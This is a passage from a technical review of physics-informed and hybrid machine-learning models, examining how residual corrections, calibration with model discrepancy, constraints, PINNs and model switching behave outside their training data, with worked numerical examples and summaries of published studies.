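A fading correction is therefore safer when the trend at the edge of the data is noise or a local effect, and worse when the trend continues. The length scale controls this tradeoff by setting how far from the data the correction extends. In the original example with one observation, the correction at x = 4 is 0.02 with a length scale of 1, and would be 1.21 with a length scale of 3.

### How wide the prior has to be

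A constant prior variance assumes that the law is about as wrong far from the data as it is nearby. Where the law is known to get worse in some direction, the modeller can let the variance grow in that direction. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks* uses the kernel

k(x, x′) = c²(xx′)^r e^(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

whose prior standard deviation at x is cx^r. For the falling ball, x is time, so the kernel allows little error early on, when the ball is slow and drag is weak, and more error later.

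With c = 2 and r = 2, the worked example's hybrid predicts 40.4 at x = 4 with a standard deviation of 32. The true value, 72, is now about one standard deviation away, but the 95% interval runs from about −22 to 103, which may be too wide for an engineer to use. With r = 1, the standard deviation at x = 4 would be only 8, and 72 would again lie far outside the interval. The single data point cannot determine r, so the modeller needs to know something about how the law fails.

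The uncertainty also grows if the modeller treats the law's coefficients as unknown. Rasmussen and Williams give formulas that update the coefficients from the data and add the remaining uncertainty about them to the variance. Suppose the slope of the law has a prior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The observation of 12 raises the estimated slope to 10.4, and the prediction at x = 4 becomes 41.6 with a standard deviation of 4.1. At x = 10, the prediction is 104 with a standard deviation of 9.2. These standard deviations account for error in the slope, but not in the form of the law. If the true law is 10x + 2x², the value at x = 10 is 300.

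Records of similar systems can supply a realistic prior. Pfingstl and Zimmermann fitted curves to data from earlier cracks, lasers and milling tools, then used the average of the fitted coefficients for the prior mean and their spread for the prior variance. This gave accurate predictions further ahead than standard priors did, and using curves derived from the physics of crack growth improved the predictions again. The method requires that the earlier systems went through the conditions the new one will face. This is often true for wear, because older machines have already worn out, but seldom true for unprecedented floods.

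### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model discrepancy

In practice, a physical model usually has parameters that nobody has measured directly, such as a friction coefficient or a rate of diffusion. Calibration means choosing their values so that the model matches observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to do this while admitting that the model is wrong even at its best setting. Their examples included radiation measurements from a nuclear release at Tomsk in Russia. The framework describes each observation as

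observation = ρ s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where s is the computer model, θ its unknown parameters, ρ a scaling factor that later versions often omit, and ε measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the computer model. It has a Gaussian process prior, usually with a mean of zero.

With θ fixed and ρ equal to 1, this framework reduces to the residual Gaussian process. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) accordingly applies the standard prediction formulas with the physical model's output as the prior mean. The framework adds joint estimation of θ and δ, and an uncertainty that covers both. O'Hagan (2015) explains in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that, far from the data, there is no information about δ and the prediction is that of the calibrated model.

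The fallback therefore depends on the calibration, and the data may not determine the slope. A slope of 10 with a discrepancy of 2, a slope of 11 with a discrepancy of 1, and a slope of 12 with no discrepancy all fit the observation of 12 at x = 1 exactly. Once the discrepancy has faded, they give 40, 44 and 48 at x = 4. More observations near x = 1 would not help, because for any slope there is a discrepancy that makes up the difference. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability.

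How the fit divides the response between the physical model and the discrepancy matters much less within the range of the data, where predictions depend only on their sum. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response.

#### A machine with friction

O’Hagan illustrates both problems with a machine that turns effort x into work. The ideal law is βx, with a true efficiency β of 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). When he fitted the ideal law without a discrepancy term to data between x = 0.1 and x = 4, 11 observations gave an efficiency of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the standard deviation fell to 0.012, but the estimate was 0.571, still well below the true value.

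Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process for the discrepancy widened the estimate so that it no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, within the data, improved with more observations. At x = 6 they were acceptable but did not improve, and farther out they got worse. O'Hagan warns that the intervals for extrapolation are wide and may still be too narrow.

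He argues that true physical parameters should extrapolate better than values that merely fit the data, but his example shows that this is not guaranteed. At x = 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work. The ideal law predicts 13 with the true efficiency of 0.65, and 11.3 with 0.565, the value that unlimited data between x = 0.1 and x = 4 would give. The wrong efficiency predicts better here because it absorbs some of the friction that the law leaves out. A true parameter improves the fallback only if the law is also nearly right, or if the modeller has a good description of what is missing.

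Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, found that they could recover the machine's true efficiency only with realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy, namely that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases. To extrapolate, the modeller also has to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the range of the data. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) notes more generally that every calibration method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the parameters accurately.

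#### Mirrors at high temperature

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, propose one such assumption. They separate the discrepancy that remains at the true parameters from that caused by wrong parameters, and assume the first has a known average, zero by default, over chosen regions of the data. In a simulation with a true parameter of 2.5, the Kennedy–O'Hagan method had a typical error of about 0.5 with either 11 or 61 observations. The new method's typical error was about 0.01. In another simulation, its estimates stayed close to the truth even when the assumed average was wrong.

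They then tested five calibration methods on mirrors from machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The mirrors reflect less light after heating. All five methods used the same simplified law of heat damage and trained on samples heated to at most 400 degrees, then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. The new method had a root mean squared error of 0.011 (the law's maximum reflectance is 0.68), and its 90% intervals contained every test value. The Kennedy–O'Hagan method had an error of 0.030, and its intervals contained 97.5% of the test values. The worst method had an error of 0.113, and its intervals contained none of the test values, although its parameter estimates looked precise.

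The test shows that the same physical law can be a good or a very poor fallback, depending on how the calibration divides the observed error between the parameters and the discrepancy. It did not include a purely learned model, so it cannot show how much the law itself helped. The company that supplied the measurements also required Li and Xiong to alter them before publication, and nobody knows the mirrors' true parameters.

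## Constraints, penalties, embedded equations and switching

A residual model falls back on a physical law if its learned correction approaches zero. Many other designs called physics-informed have no such fallback, and even a strictly enforced constraint can leave the network to determine most of the prediction. Outside the training data, the important factor is how much of the prediction the physics determines.

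### Hard constraints

Suppose a pipe carries 10 litres of water a second to a junction with two outlets, and a network has to predict the outflows q₁ and q₂. No water collects at the junction, so the outflows must add up to 10. A developer can make this rule impossible to break by letting the network predict only a share s between 0 and 1, and then computing

q₁ = 10s and q₂ = 10(1 − s).

For any input, however strange, the network now predicts two non-negative outflows that add up to 10. If the true split is 7 and 3, it can still predict 2 and 8. The constraint has removed one of the two unknowns, but the network extrapolates the other as it would without any physics.

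The constraint does limit the error. With a true split of 7 and 3, neither outflow can be wrong by more than 7, whereas an unconstrained network could predict 500. This limit requires both outflows to be non-negative, because conservation alone would allow 500 and −490. The limit also grows with the inflow. At 1,000 litres a second and the same proportions, each outflow could be wrong by up to 700. Further rules can narrow the range of predictions. For example, if the first outlet always takes at least half the water, an inflow of 10 can only be split between 5 and 5 and 10 and 0.

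A monotonicity constraint, which requires that a prediction never fall as a given input rises, is also incomplete. It would prevent a river model from predicting a smaller flood for a larger storm, but it would still allow the Swiss LSTM's predictions to level off, because a constant prediction satisfies the constraint.

Another method lets the network predict freely and then moves its output to the nearest point that satisfies the rules. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) builds this projection into the network and satisfies the rules to machine precision. At the junction, a raw prediction of 6 and 9 adds up to 15 instead of 10, so the projection subtracts 2.5 from each, giving 3.5 and 6.5. For a linear rule that the true values obey, projection never increases the straight-line distance to the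 truth, which here falls from 6.1 to 4.9. It can still make a single value worse, and in this example the error in q₁ grows from 1 to 3.5.

*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that hard and soft methods often ignore uncertainty. It treats the constraint as a noisy measurement that updates a probabilistic prediction, which changes less certain values more. Suppose two predictions, 6 and 9, have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 and must sum to exactly 10. The update returns 5.7 and 4.3. With the standard deviations swapped, it returns 1.3 and 8.7. The benefit therefore depends on realistic uncertainty estimates, which networks often fail to provide outside their training data.

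A hard constraint can also be wrong. If a tenth of the water leaks away at the junction, the true outflows are 6.3 and 2.7, and the constrained network cannot predict them even with unlimited data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a wrong hard constraint biases a model in ways a soft penalty would not. Suppose training instead minimises (T − 9)² + λ(T − 10)², where T is the predicted total, 9 is the measured total, 10 is the total if nothing leaked and λ is the penalty weight. The measurements then partly correct the wrong rule, giving T = (9 + 10λ)/(1 + λ), which is 9.5 for λ = 1 and about 9.1 for λ = 0.1.

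### Soft constraints and the PINN loss

A PINN applies such a penalty to a differential equation. In the general form that Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) analyse in *On the convergence of PINNs*, training minimises

L(θ) = (λ_d/n) Σ |u_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ|² + (λ_e/n_e) Σ |u_θ(aⱼ) − h(aⱼ)|² + (1/n_r) Σ F(u_θ, rₖ)².

Here u_θ is a network with weights θ. The first sum compares it with n measurements yᵢ. The second compares it with known values h at n_e points on the boundary or at the starting time. The third penalizes F, the amount by which the network violates the physical equation, at n_r chosen points called collocation points. The factors λ_d and λ_e set the relative weight of the terms.

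Because the third sum covers finitely many points, the loss does not change if the network violates the equation between or beyond them. Even at the points, training may leave a small violation if this allows a better fit to the measurements.

#### Between the collocation points

Doumèche and colleagues prove that the violations between collocation points can be arbitrarily large. In one example, an object is slowed by friction and its position u obeys mu″ + γu′ = 0, where m is its mass and γ the friction coefficient. A network can stay flat around every collocation point and jump steeply in between to pass through all the measurements. Where it is flat, both derivatives are zero and the equation holds. The training loss then approaches zero while the average violation over the whole interval grows without limit. Adding collocation points does not rule out such solutions, and the network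 needs only about as many units per layer as there are measurements.

In their second example, a heated wire turns cold immediately after the start. A temperature of zero satisfies the heat equation, and the sudden drop fits between the starting time and the first collocation points. The proofs extend to equations for waves, fluids and electromagnetic fields, but they show only that such solutions exist, not that training will find them. To prevent such solutions, Doumèche and colleagues penalise large weights, which limits how steeply the network's output can change. If the penalty has a suitable strength, minimising the training loss also minimises the true loss over the whole region as the number of points grows.

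Training does find solutions of this kind. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained a PINN on an equation describing a wave that moves at constant speed. At a speed of 50, the network predicted zero over most of the region. Where the predictions violated the equation strongly, the violation was smaller at the collocation points than between them. The training loss became small, but the same loss computed on a much larger set of random points did not.

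For another wave equation, earlier researchers had succeeded using high-precision arithmetic and 10,201 collocation points in the region. Andersen and Matsubara found that the same approach failed with 144 points, but worked when they also penalised how quickly the violation of the equation changed around each point.

*Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2020) gives conditions under which a low training loss implies a small error. There must be enough collocation points, and the equation must be stable, meaning that small disturbances change its solution only slightly. These conditions concern the region the points cover.

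#### Beyond the collocation points

PINNs usually use hyperbolic tangent units. Far enough along any straight line in input space, the first layer's units level off and the prediction approaches a constant, whatever the equation. For example, suppose a PINN has learned the growth law u′ = u from a starting value of 1, with collocation points up to t = 3, where u is about 20. At t = 6 the law gives 403. If the network has levelled off at 25, its error is 378, which the training loss did not penalise because there were no collocation points beyond t = 3.

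Collocation points need no measurements, so the developer could have placed some between t = 3 and t = 6. The law and the starting value would then determine the answer there, if training succeeded and the law still held. A purely learned model has no equivalent. However, the developer must know before training where the model will be used, and the equation needs enough boundary or starting values to have a single solution. The friction equation alone, for instance, allows the object to rest at any position.

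Small violations of soft constraints can also accumulate when a model takes its own predictions as inputs, as *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out. If each step adds 0.1% to the total mass, the training penalty is tiny, but after 1,000 steps the predicted mass is 2.7 times the original.

*Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025), a review, recommends hard constraints by default and soft ones for loose requirements or for rules that are hard to build in or slow training down. The differential equations in standard PINNs are hard to build in or slow training down, but developers can still use hard constraints for simpler conditions. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) does this for the flow around a wing section, where the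 air must be at rest on the wing's surface. With a soft constraint, the predicted point where the oncoming air stops was ahead of the wing instead of on its leading edge. The hard constraint captured the wing's shape and improved the predicted pressure.

### Networks that set physical parameters

When a network sets the parameters of a physical model, as in the Swiss hybrid, the equations hold for every input, but the network may still be extrapolating.

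For example, the speed of a one-kilogram ball dropped from a tower changes at the rate v′ = 9.8 − cv² and approaches a top speed of √(9.8/c). With the true drag coefficient, c = 0.4, the top speed is 4.95 metres per second. A network that estimates c from an object's size and shape might return 0.1 for an unfamiliar shape, which doubles the predicted top speed to 9.9. At c = 0 the predicted speed increases forever, and at c = −0.1 drag pushes the ball downward, so the predicted speed becomes infinite after 1.6 seconds.

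Bounds exclude the last two cases. The developer can compute

c = 0.2 + 0.6 × S(z),

where z is the network's raw output and S is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The coefficient then stays between 0.2 and 0.8, and the top speed between 3.5 and 7.0. In this equation, a fourfold range of the parameter produces only a twofold range of speeds. Other equations amplify parameter errors. With a growth law e^(rt), a fourfold range of r, from 0.1 to 0.4, gives anything from 2.7 to 55 at t = 10.

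The bounds must come from knowledge of the system. Wide bounds give little protection, but narrow ones may exclude the true value. For example, an object with a parachute could have a drag coefficient far above 0.8. The bounds also affect what the model falls back to as the inputs move away from the data. If z keeps growing, c ends up at one of its limits, so the physical model runs with an extreme parameter instead of a typical one. If z fades to zero, as a residual model's correction can, and S(0) is one half, c returns to the middle of its range.

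A network with too much freedom can stop the equations from restricting the model. Suppose the ball's equation leaves out drag and says only v′ = a, with a network that sets a separately at every moment. This model can reproduce any motion, so obeying the equation guarantees nothing outside the data. Keeping a constant during each fall would restrict the motion, but incorrectly, because drag would still be missing.

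Training a physical part and a network together can cause a related problem, in which the two learn large opposing terms that may not cancel outside the training data. *PE-MHL* (Hassaballa and Lazar, 2026) added a network to a simple cubic curve that stood in for a physical model. When both were trained on squared error alone, their sum fitted the data, but the two parts became near mirror images that cancelled each other. Hassaballa and Lazar then added a penalty that kept the curve's coefficients close to their initial estimates, and each part learned a distinct share of the function. The same penalty could keep physical parameters near their measured values.

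### Switching to a physical model

A developer can also keep the learned and physical models separate and switch between them. The combined prediction is

(1 − φ) × learned prediction + φ × physical prediction,

where φ is 0 for familiar cases and 1 for unfamiliar ones. An abrupt switch uses only those two values, and a gradual one also uses values in between.

In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to correct the temperature, humidity and wind in a physical climate model. The corrected simulation crashed after 38 days. They then added a detector that turned the correction off wherever a column of air looked unlike the training data.

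The simplest detector checked whether each temperature in the column lay within its training range. It prevented the crash, but over a simulated year the temperature error was 5.15 degrees, worse than the 2.09 degrees of the physical model with no learned correction. A detector that measured how similar the whole column was to the training columns reduced the error to 1.53 degrees and turned the correction off in about half of all columns.

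In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) switch gradually from a network to a conventional cloud scheme. The network predicts the effects of storm clouds and its own error, and the model ranks that predicted error against the errors predicted for a set of familiar cases. In one setting, the network has full control up to the 20th percentile and a 75% share at the 30th, and the conventional scheme takes over completely at the 60th. Several versions gave better rainfall statistics than the conventional scheme alone. But the network learned to predict its error from the same training data, so this estimate can also fail under shift. Heuer and colleagues concede that a separate detector like Sanford's might be more reliable in that case.

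#### The Plug-and-Play framework

*Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for robots to predict the motion of obstacles such as swinging cables. A fast LSTM makes the ordinary predictions, and a slower physical model takes over when the LSTM fails.

1. Tan and colleagues train the LSTM and record its errors on familiar calibration cases.
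2. From these errors, they use conformal prediction to set a threshold C that a new familiar case exceeds at most 10% of the time.
3. The LSTM predicts the new object's motion, and the system compares this with what the object then does. An error above C counts as unfamiliar.
4. The physical model learns from the observations of the new object, and a numerical solver computes the rest of the motion.

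The physical model in the last step is a port-Hamiltonian system, which describes motion through energy:

∂x/∂t = (J − R) δH/δx + Gu.

The state x describes the object's motion and shape, H is its total energy and δH/δx is how that energy changes with the state. J moves energy between forms, R removes it through friction, and Gu is the influence of outside forces. Without outside forces, the object's energy cannot rise. Tan and colleagues assume that they know the form of J, R and G, and use a Gaussian process to learn the energy function. The guarantee that energy cannot rise therefore applies to the learned energy, which may differ from the real one.

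The LSTM was trained on simulated swings of a rigid body, then tested on about one second of film of a real 42-centimetre spring fixed at both ends. Its errors on the spring were far above the threshold. All the models in the comparison then learned from the first 80% of the film and predicted the remaining 20%. The port-Hamiltonian model had a smaller error throughout than a retrained LSTM or an ordinary Gaussian process, neither of which predicted the motion accurately.

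This is encouraging evidence for learning physics from few observations, but it comes from one film of one spring, and the change from a rigid body to a spring was large and easy to detect. It is also weak evidence that the switch works as a safeguard, because the score requires the observed outcome. The alarm therefore comes only after the LSTM has made its error, and the physical model then needs data from the new object before it can predict anything. A drone approaching an unfamiliar cable may collide with it after the first bad prediction.

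#### Uncertainty-driven phase fields

Storm, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing Data-Driven and Physics-Based Constitutive Models using Uncertainty-Driven Phase Fields*, switch material models before an error occurs. They simulate structures under load by dividing them into small elements. At many points in each element, a material model converts strain (how far the material has deformed) into stress (the internal force per unit of area). For composites, an accurate material model may itself need a computationally demanding simulation, so engineers would like to use a learned substitute wherever it is reliable.

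The substitute here is a residual model, in which a Gaussian process corrects a linear elastic law. It falls back on the elastic law, which is wrong once the material begins to deform permanently. The switch is meant to replace the substitute before this error matters. The simulation handles each load increase as follows.

1. The Gaussian process reports its standard deviation at every point. The largest value among the stress components pushes φ upward.
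2. A constant b pushes φ down, so small uncertainties have no effect. Two further terms smooth φ across neighbouring points and favour values near 0 or 1. Together these form a phase-field equation, a tool that physicists use to describe boundaries such as that between ice and water.
3. Each point uses the substitute if φ is below 0.01, the accurate model if φ is above 0.99, and a weighted average in between. With stresses of 60 and 50 from the two models and φ = 0.25, the result is 57.5.
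4. The solver finds the deformation at which the forces balance. It then repeats the cycle up to three times, because the new deformation changes the uncertainty.

Permanent deformation at a point depends on that point's history, so when the accurate model takes over, it first has to recompute all the earlier load steps there.

In the first test, Storm and colleagues stretched a bar with a narrow middle by 2%. A substitute trained on only ten loading curves missed the permanent deformation when used alone. In the mixture, the accurate model took over in the middle of the bar from the seventh load step, and the result closely matched a simulation that used the accurate model everywhere. With only one cycle per load step, the switch happened about one step late and the result depended on the step size.

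In a plate with holes, more training data reduced the use of the accurate model only up to a point, because some strains exceeded the 10% limit of the training data. With very little data, the repeated cycles could make the mixture call the accurate model more often than a full simulation would.

Storm and colleagues measured errors against the same accurate model, so their study tests the switch but cannot show how well the method works when the physical model is also wrong. To limit the computation needed for the tests, they chose a material model about as fast as the substitute. They therefore counted how often the simulation called the material model instead of measuring time saved.

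### Missed detections, false alarms and jumps

A missed detection leaves the learned model in use when it should not be. In the phase-field study, this can happen when part of a structure relaxes, because the model receives only the current strain. With the study's material constants, a strip pulled to 2% strain carries a stress of about 52 megapascals, but one pulled to 3% and then relaxed to 2% carries about 32. The model was trained only on increasing loads, so it predicts roughly 52 in both cases, and its uncertainty is low because the training data covered 2% strain. Some points near the notches of a test plate did relax, although Storm and colleagues found little effect on the overall result. Any detector that checks only inputs can miss a change in the relation between input and outcome.

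The Plug-and-Play score would detect such a change because it measures the error itself, but its threshold controls only the rate of false alarms. Tan and colleagues describe a case above the threshold as unfamiliar with 90% probability, but the calibration does not support that claim. If 10 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar and the score flags all of them, it also raises about 99 false alarms among the 990 familiar cases, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

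The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. In the phase-field study, a false alarm only adds computing time, because the accurate model is right by construction. In a climate or river model, it replaces a good learned prediction with a physical one that may be worse. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The best threshold depends on how accurate each model is in cases near it, and developers have the least data for those cases.

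Switching from the learned model to the physical model can itself cause errors. If the learned model predicts a stress of 60 at the threshold and the physical model predicts 50, an abrupt switch makes the predicted stress drop by 10 after a tiny change in strain. In a structural simulation, this can stop the solver from finding a balance of forces. Storm and colleagues compared the phase field with two simpler rules that set φ separately at each point, one abrupt and one gradual. The simpler rules were almost as accurate and called the accurate model less often, but at high thresholds they needed many more solver steps and failed more often.

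Averaging predictions can introduce errors of its own. If two predictions each conserve mass, so does their average, but averaging does not preserve every physical law. Suppose one model predicts that a pendulum is moving left at 2 metres per second and another predicts that it is moving right at the same speed. Each gives the correct kinetic energy, but their average is a pendulum at rest, with no kinetic energy. Similarly, averaging two flood forecasts that disagree about the time of the peak can produce two lower peaks.

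The table compares what the designs return when the data run out.

| Design | What still holds outside the data | What the model returns there |
|---|---|---|
| Purely learned model | Only limits set by the architecture | A straight line, a constant or a value below a ceiling |
| Residual model, fading correction | The return to the physical law | The law's prediction, right or wrong |
| Residual model, other corrections | No return to the law | The law plus an extrapolated correction |
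| Hard constraint | The chosen rule | The network's extrapolation, limited to answers that obey the rule |
| PINN | Nothing beyond the collocation points | The network's extrapolation, usually levelling off far away |
| Embedded equations, bounded parameters | The equations and the parameter limits | The physical model's prediction, possibly with extreme parameters |
| Switch triggered by observed error | Nothing until an error appears | The learned prediction first, then the physical model's once it has new data |
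| Switch triggered by uncertainty | The handover, if the uncertainty rises | The physical model's prediction, or the learned one if the detector misses the change |

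## Tests on simulated systems, with right and wrong physics

In a simulated test, researchers write the equations that produce the data, so they know the true answer even far outside the training range. They can choose whether the law inside a model matches the law behind the data, and they can change one part of the model at a time to see which errors disappear. Errors are much harder to trace with a real river or bridge, because a wrong prediction could come from the law, the learned part or the measurements.

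These tests are often too easy. A hybrid may contain the exact equation that generated its test data, which engineers rarely have for a real system. The researchers also choose the shift, so they know in advance where the model will have to work. Success in simulation is therefore weak evidence about real systems, where the law is only approximately right, though failure despite these advantages is more informative.

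### A valid law with badly estimated parameters

A hybrid needs a pendulum's natural frequency to predict how the pendulum will swing. Many hybrids estimate such parameters with an encoder, a network that takes a short recording of the system as input. The equations then compute the rest of the motion. The equations hold for any frequency, but the encoder has learned only from the frequencies in its training data.

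Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, tested such hybrids on systems of the form

dy/dt = F(y, z) + G(y, w),

where y is the state of the system, F is the known law with physical parameters z, and G is a network that supplies what the law leaves out. The encoder estimates z and also w, a set of numbers describing the unmodelled effects. One of the hybrids, APHYNITY, keeps G as small as possible while still fitting the data, so that the law explains as much as it can.

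The law left out friction in the first system, a pendulum, and resistance in the second, an electrical circuit. In the third, two substances spread and reacted on a grid of 32 by 32 points. The hybrid contained the diffusion equation but had to learn the reactions. The diffusion coefficient of one substance was between 0.001 and 0.002 in training and between 0.002 and 0.004 in the test. The hybrid received one second of the process as input and predicted the next four.

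Wehenkel and colleagues reported the natural logarithm of the mean squared error, which for reaction–diffusion was −2.9 on familiar cases and 1.0 on shifted ones. The table shows APHYNITY's results converted back to mean squared errors.

| System | Familiar cases | Shifted cases | Shifted cases after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
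| Reaction–diffusion | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

The hybrid's error grew about fiftyfold on the shifted cases, even though the diffusion equation was still valid for them. The encoder was operating outside its training range and returned wrong coefficients, which the hybrid then used to solve the equation.

A small parameter error can ruin a long forecast. Suppose a pendulum has a frequency of 1.0 radian per second and the encoder returns 1.5, the lowest value in its training data. For small swings, the predicted and true motions drift out of phase by half a radian every second. After about six seconds, the hybrid places the pendulum on the wrong side. The predicted motion still looks like that of a real pendulum, so a check for physical plausibility would not reveal the mistake.

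#### Expert augmentation

The last column of the table shows the effect of a repair that Wehenkel and colleagues call expert augmentation. It uses the law to produce the training cases the encoder lacked.

1. Train the hybrid on the recorded data.
2. Choose a range of physical parameters that covers both the training cases and the expected new ones.
3. For each recorded case, keep the encoder's estimate of the unmodelled effects, draw new physical parameters from the chosen range, and simulate the outcome with the hybrid.
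4. Freeze the learned term G and retrain only the encoder, on the recorded and simulated cases together. The physical parameters of the simulated cases are known, so the encoder can also learn from them directly.

On reaction–diffusion, the logarithmic error on shifted cases fell back to −2.9, the same as on familiar cases before the repair. Since the last step changes only the encoder, this recovery shows that the encoder caused the failure.

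The circuit improved much less. Wehenkel and colleagues suggest that its parameters are hard to identify from the recorded signals, which would leave the learned term inexact and the simulated training cases slightly wrong. The method also assumes that the unmodelled effects stay similar. Augmentation still helped when friction or the reaction rate also moved outside its training range, but it helped less as that shift grew.

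These conditions are close to ideal for the repair, because the simulated systems were the sum of a known and an unknown term, as the hybrid assumes, and the chosen parameter range covered the test cases. Too narrow a range leaves some new cases unprotected, while too wide a range can reduce accuracy on familiar cases. The simulated tests included no purely learned model, so they show that hybrids can fail badly under shift, but not whether purely learned models fail worse.

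Another test used films of a real double pendulum to compare hybrids with the frictionless equations alone and with a purely learned model. The hybrids trained on the last 16 seconds of each film, when the pendulum had slowed down, and predicted its faster motion in the first 12 seconds. The augmented version of APHYNITY had a lower error than either alternative. This is direct evidence for the hybrid, although it comes from 21 films of one device and three training runs per model.

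### PINNs beyond their training region

A PINN's training penalizes violations of the physical law only at its collocation points, and tests on equations with known solutions show how large the errors beyond those points can be.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, trained PINNs on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on times from 0.8 to 1. They used three standard equations: Allen–Cahn (the separation of a mixture into two phases), Korteweg–de Vries (waves in shallow water) and Burgers (a steepening wave with some viscosity). The equations and boundary conditions were correct and stayed the same between training and testing.

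A standard PINN had errors of 20%, 15% and 9% of the size of the solution. The researchers then replaced the units in the last layer with adjustable combinations of standard functions and retrained that layer on 80 extra collocation points where the network violated the equation most. The errors fell to 12%, 8% and 6%, an average reduction of about 40%.

The extra points came from the gap between the training and test periods, from 0.5 to 0.8. Before retraining, the network had to extrapolate at least 0.3 time units beyond its collocation points. Afterwards, the collocation points extended to the start of the test period, so some of the gain comes from the shorter extrapolation. The extra points required no measurements, though. For Allen–Cahn, the new units alone reduced the error from 20% to 16%, and retraining alone reduced it to 17%.

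#### A wrong solution to the right equation

If the equation is known, an obvious remedy is to place collocation points in the very conditions that the model has to predict. Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, show that this can fail too. They considered the steady form of the Allen–Cahn equation,

∇²u + λ(u − u³) = 0,

in which ∇²u measures how u differs from its surroundings and λ sets the strength of the separation. A value of u = 0 everywhere satisfies this equation exactly, since both terms vanish. For a large enough λ there are also solutions with a non-zero pattern, and the researchers wanted one of those.

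PINNs trained directly at the target converged to a prediction of zero every time. Their relative error, the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true solution, was therefore 1.00. The violation of the equation was nearly zero, so the predictions would have passed a physical check based on it.

Mousavi and colleagues also trained neural operators, networks that take an equation's parameters and return a whole solution. They penalised violations of the equation across a range of parameters during training. For the Allen–Cahn equation, the operator's relative error was 0.0015 within that range and 0.78 at a target outside it. For the Burgers equation, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.12. For a fluid stirred by a moving lid, it rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the Reynolds number was four times the training maximum.

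These extrapolated answers were all inaccurate but had roughly the right shape. The researchers used each one as a guide for a new PINN, penalising departures from the guide early in training and then reducing that penalty to zero. With a guide that was 78% wrong, the Allen–Cahn error fell to 0.0037. For the stirred fluid, the error fell from 0.98 with an unguided PINN to 0.066 with a guided one.

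The guide helped because it selected among solutions that satisfied the equation equally well. Mousavi and colleagues had built a non-zero pattern into the operator's output to keep it away from zero. That choice required knowing which solution was wanted, and it contributed as much to the correct final prediction as the equation did.

#### A simulated power grid

*Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues, 2025) compares a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with purely learned models. The task was to predict the next state of a small simulated electricity grid with generators and battery storage. One set of training cases came from two automatic controllers, one skilled and one random, so it included only the states those controllers reached. The other set covered the whole range of possible states. The PINN was trained only on the grid's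 equations, at points spread across that range.

| Model | Training cases | Squared error on controllers' states | Squared error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Controllers' states | 0.28 | 92.9 |
| Linear regression | Controllers' states | 15.7 | 30,129 |
| Boosted decision trees | Whole range | 6.46 | 0.53 |
| PINN | Equations, whole range | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The first two rows show how badly purely learned models can fail outside their training data. Linear regression did worst because it extended its linear fit to states where that fit no longer held.

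The PINN's training points covered the whole range, so neither test required it to extrapolate, although Cestero Portu and colleagues interpret its results as generalisation beyond the training data. The decision trees trained on the whole range are a fairer comparison. They come close to the PINN over that range, which suggests that wider coverage explains most of the gap between 92.9 and 0.41. On the controllers' states the PINN's error is still about twelve times smaller, but physics may not account for all of that difference, because the PINN is also a smooth network and not a set of decision trees.

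The equations did let the PINN train anywhere without recorded outcomes. That is valuable for a real grid, where nobody wants to collect examples of dangerous states. It matters less in a simulation, because the simulator can also supply outcomes for those states.

### How much data a known pattern can replace

Another way to measure the value of physics is to ask how much of the operating range the training data must cover before a model becomes accurate enough. Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, did this with three Gaussian processes on the surface

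y = √|x₂| sin(4x₁),

which repeats regularly in the x₁ direction. They increased the share of the x₁ range with training data in steps of 10% until the normalised squared error stayed below 10% in all nine training runs.

An ordinary Gaussian process needed data from 80% of the range. A second process used a kernel that treats points a whole number of periods apart as similar. It had to learn the period to within 10% of the true value, and needed data from 60% of the range. A third, with the period fixed at its true value, needed 20%.

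The last two probably differ so much because timing errors accumulate. If the learned period is 2% too long, a prediction ten periods beyond the data lags by a fifth of a cycle, so it places the system near the middle of its swing when it is actually at a peak. Learning the period more precisely requires data from more cycles.

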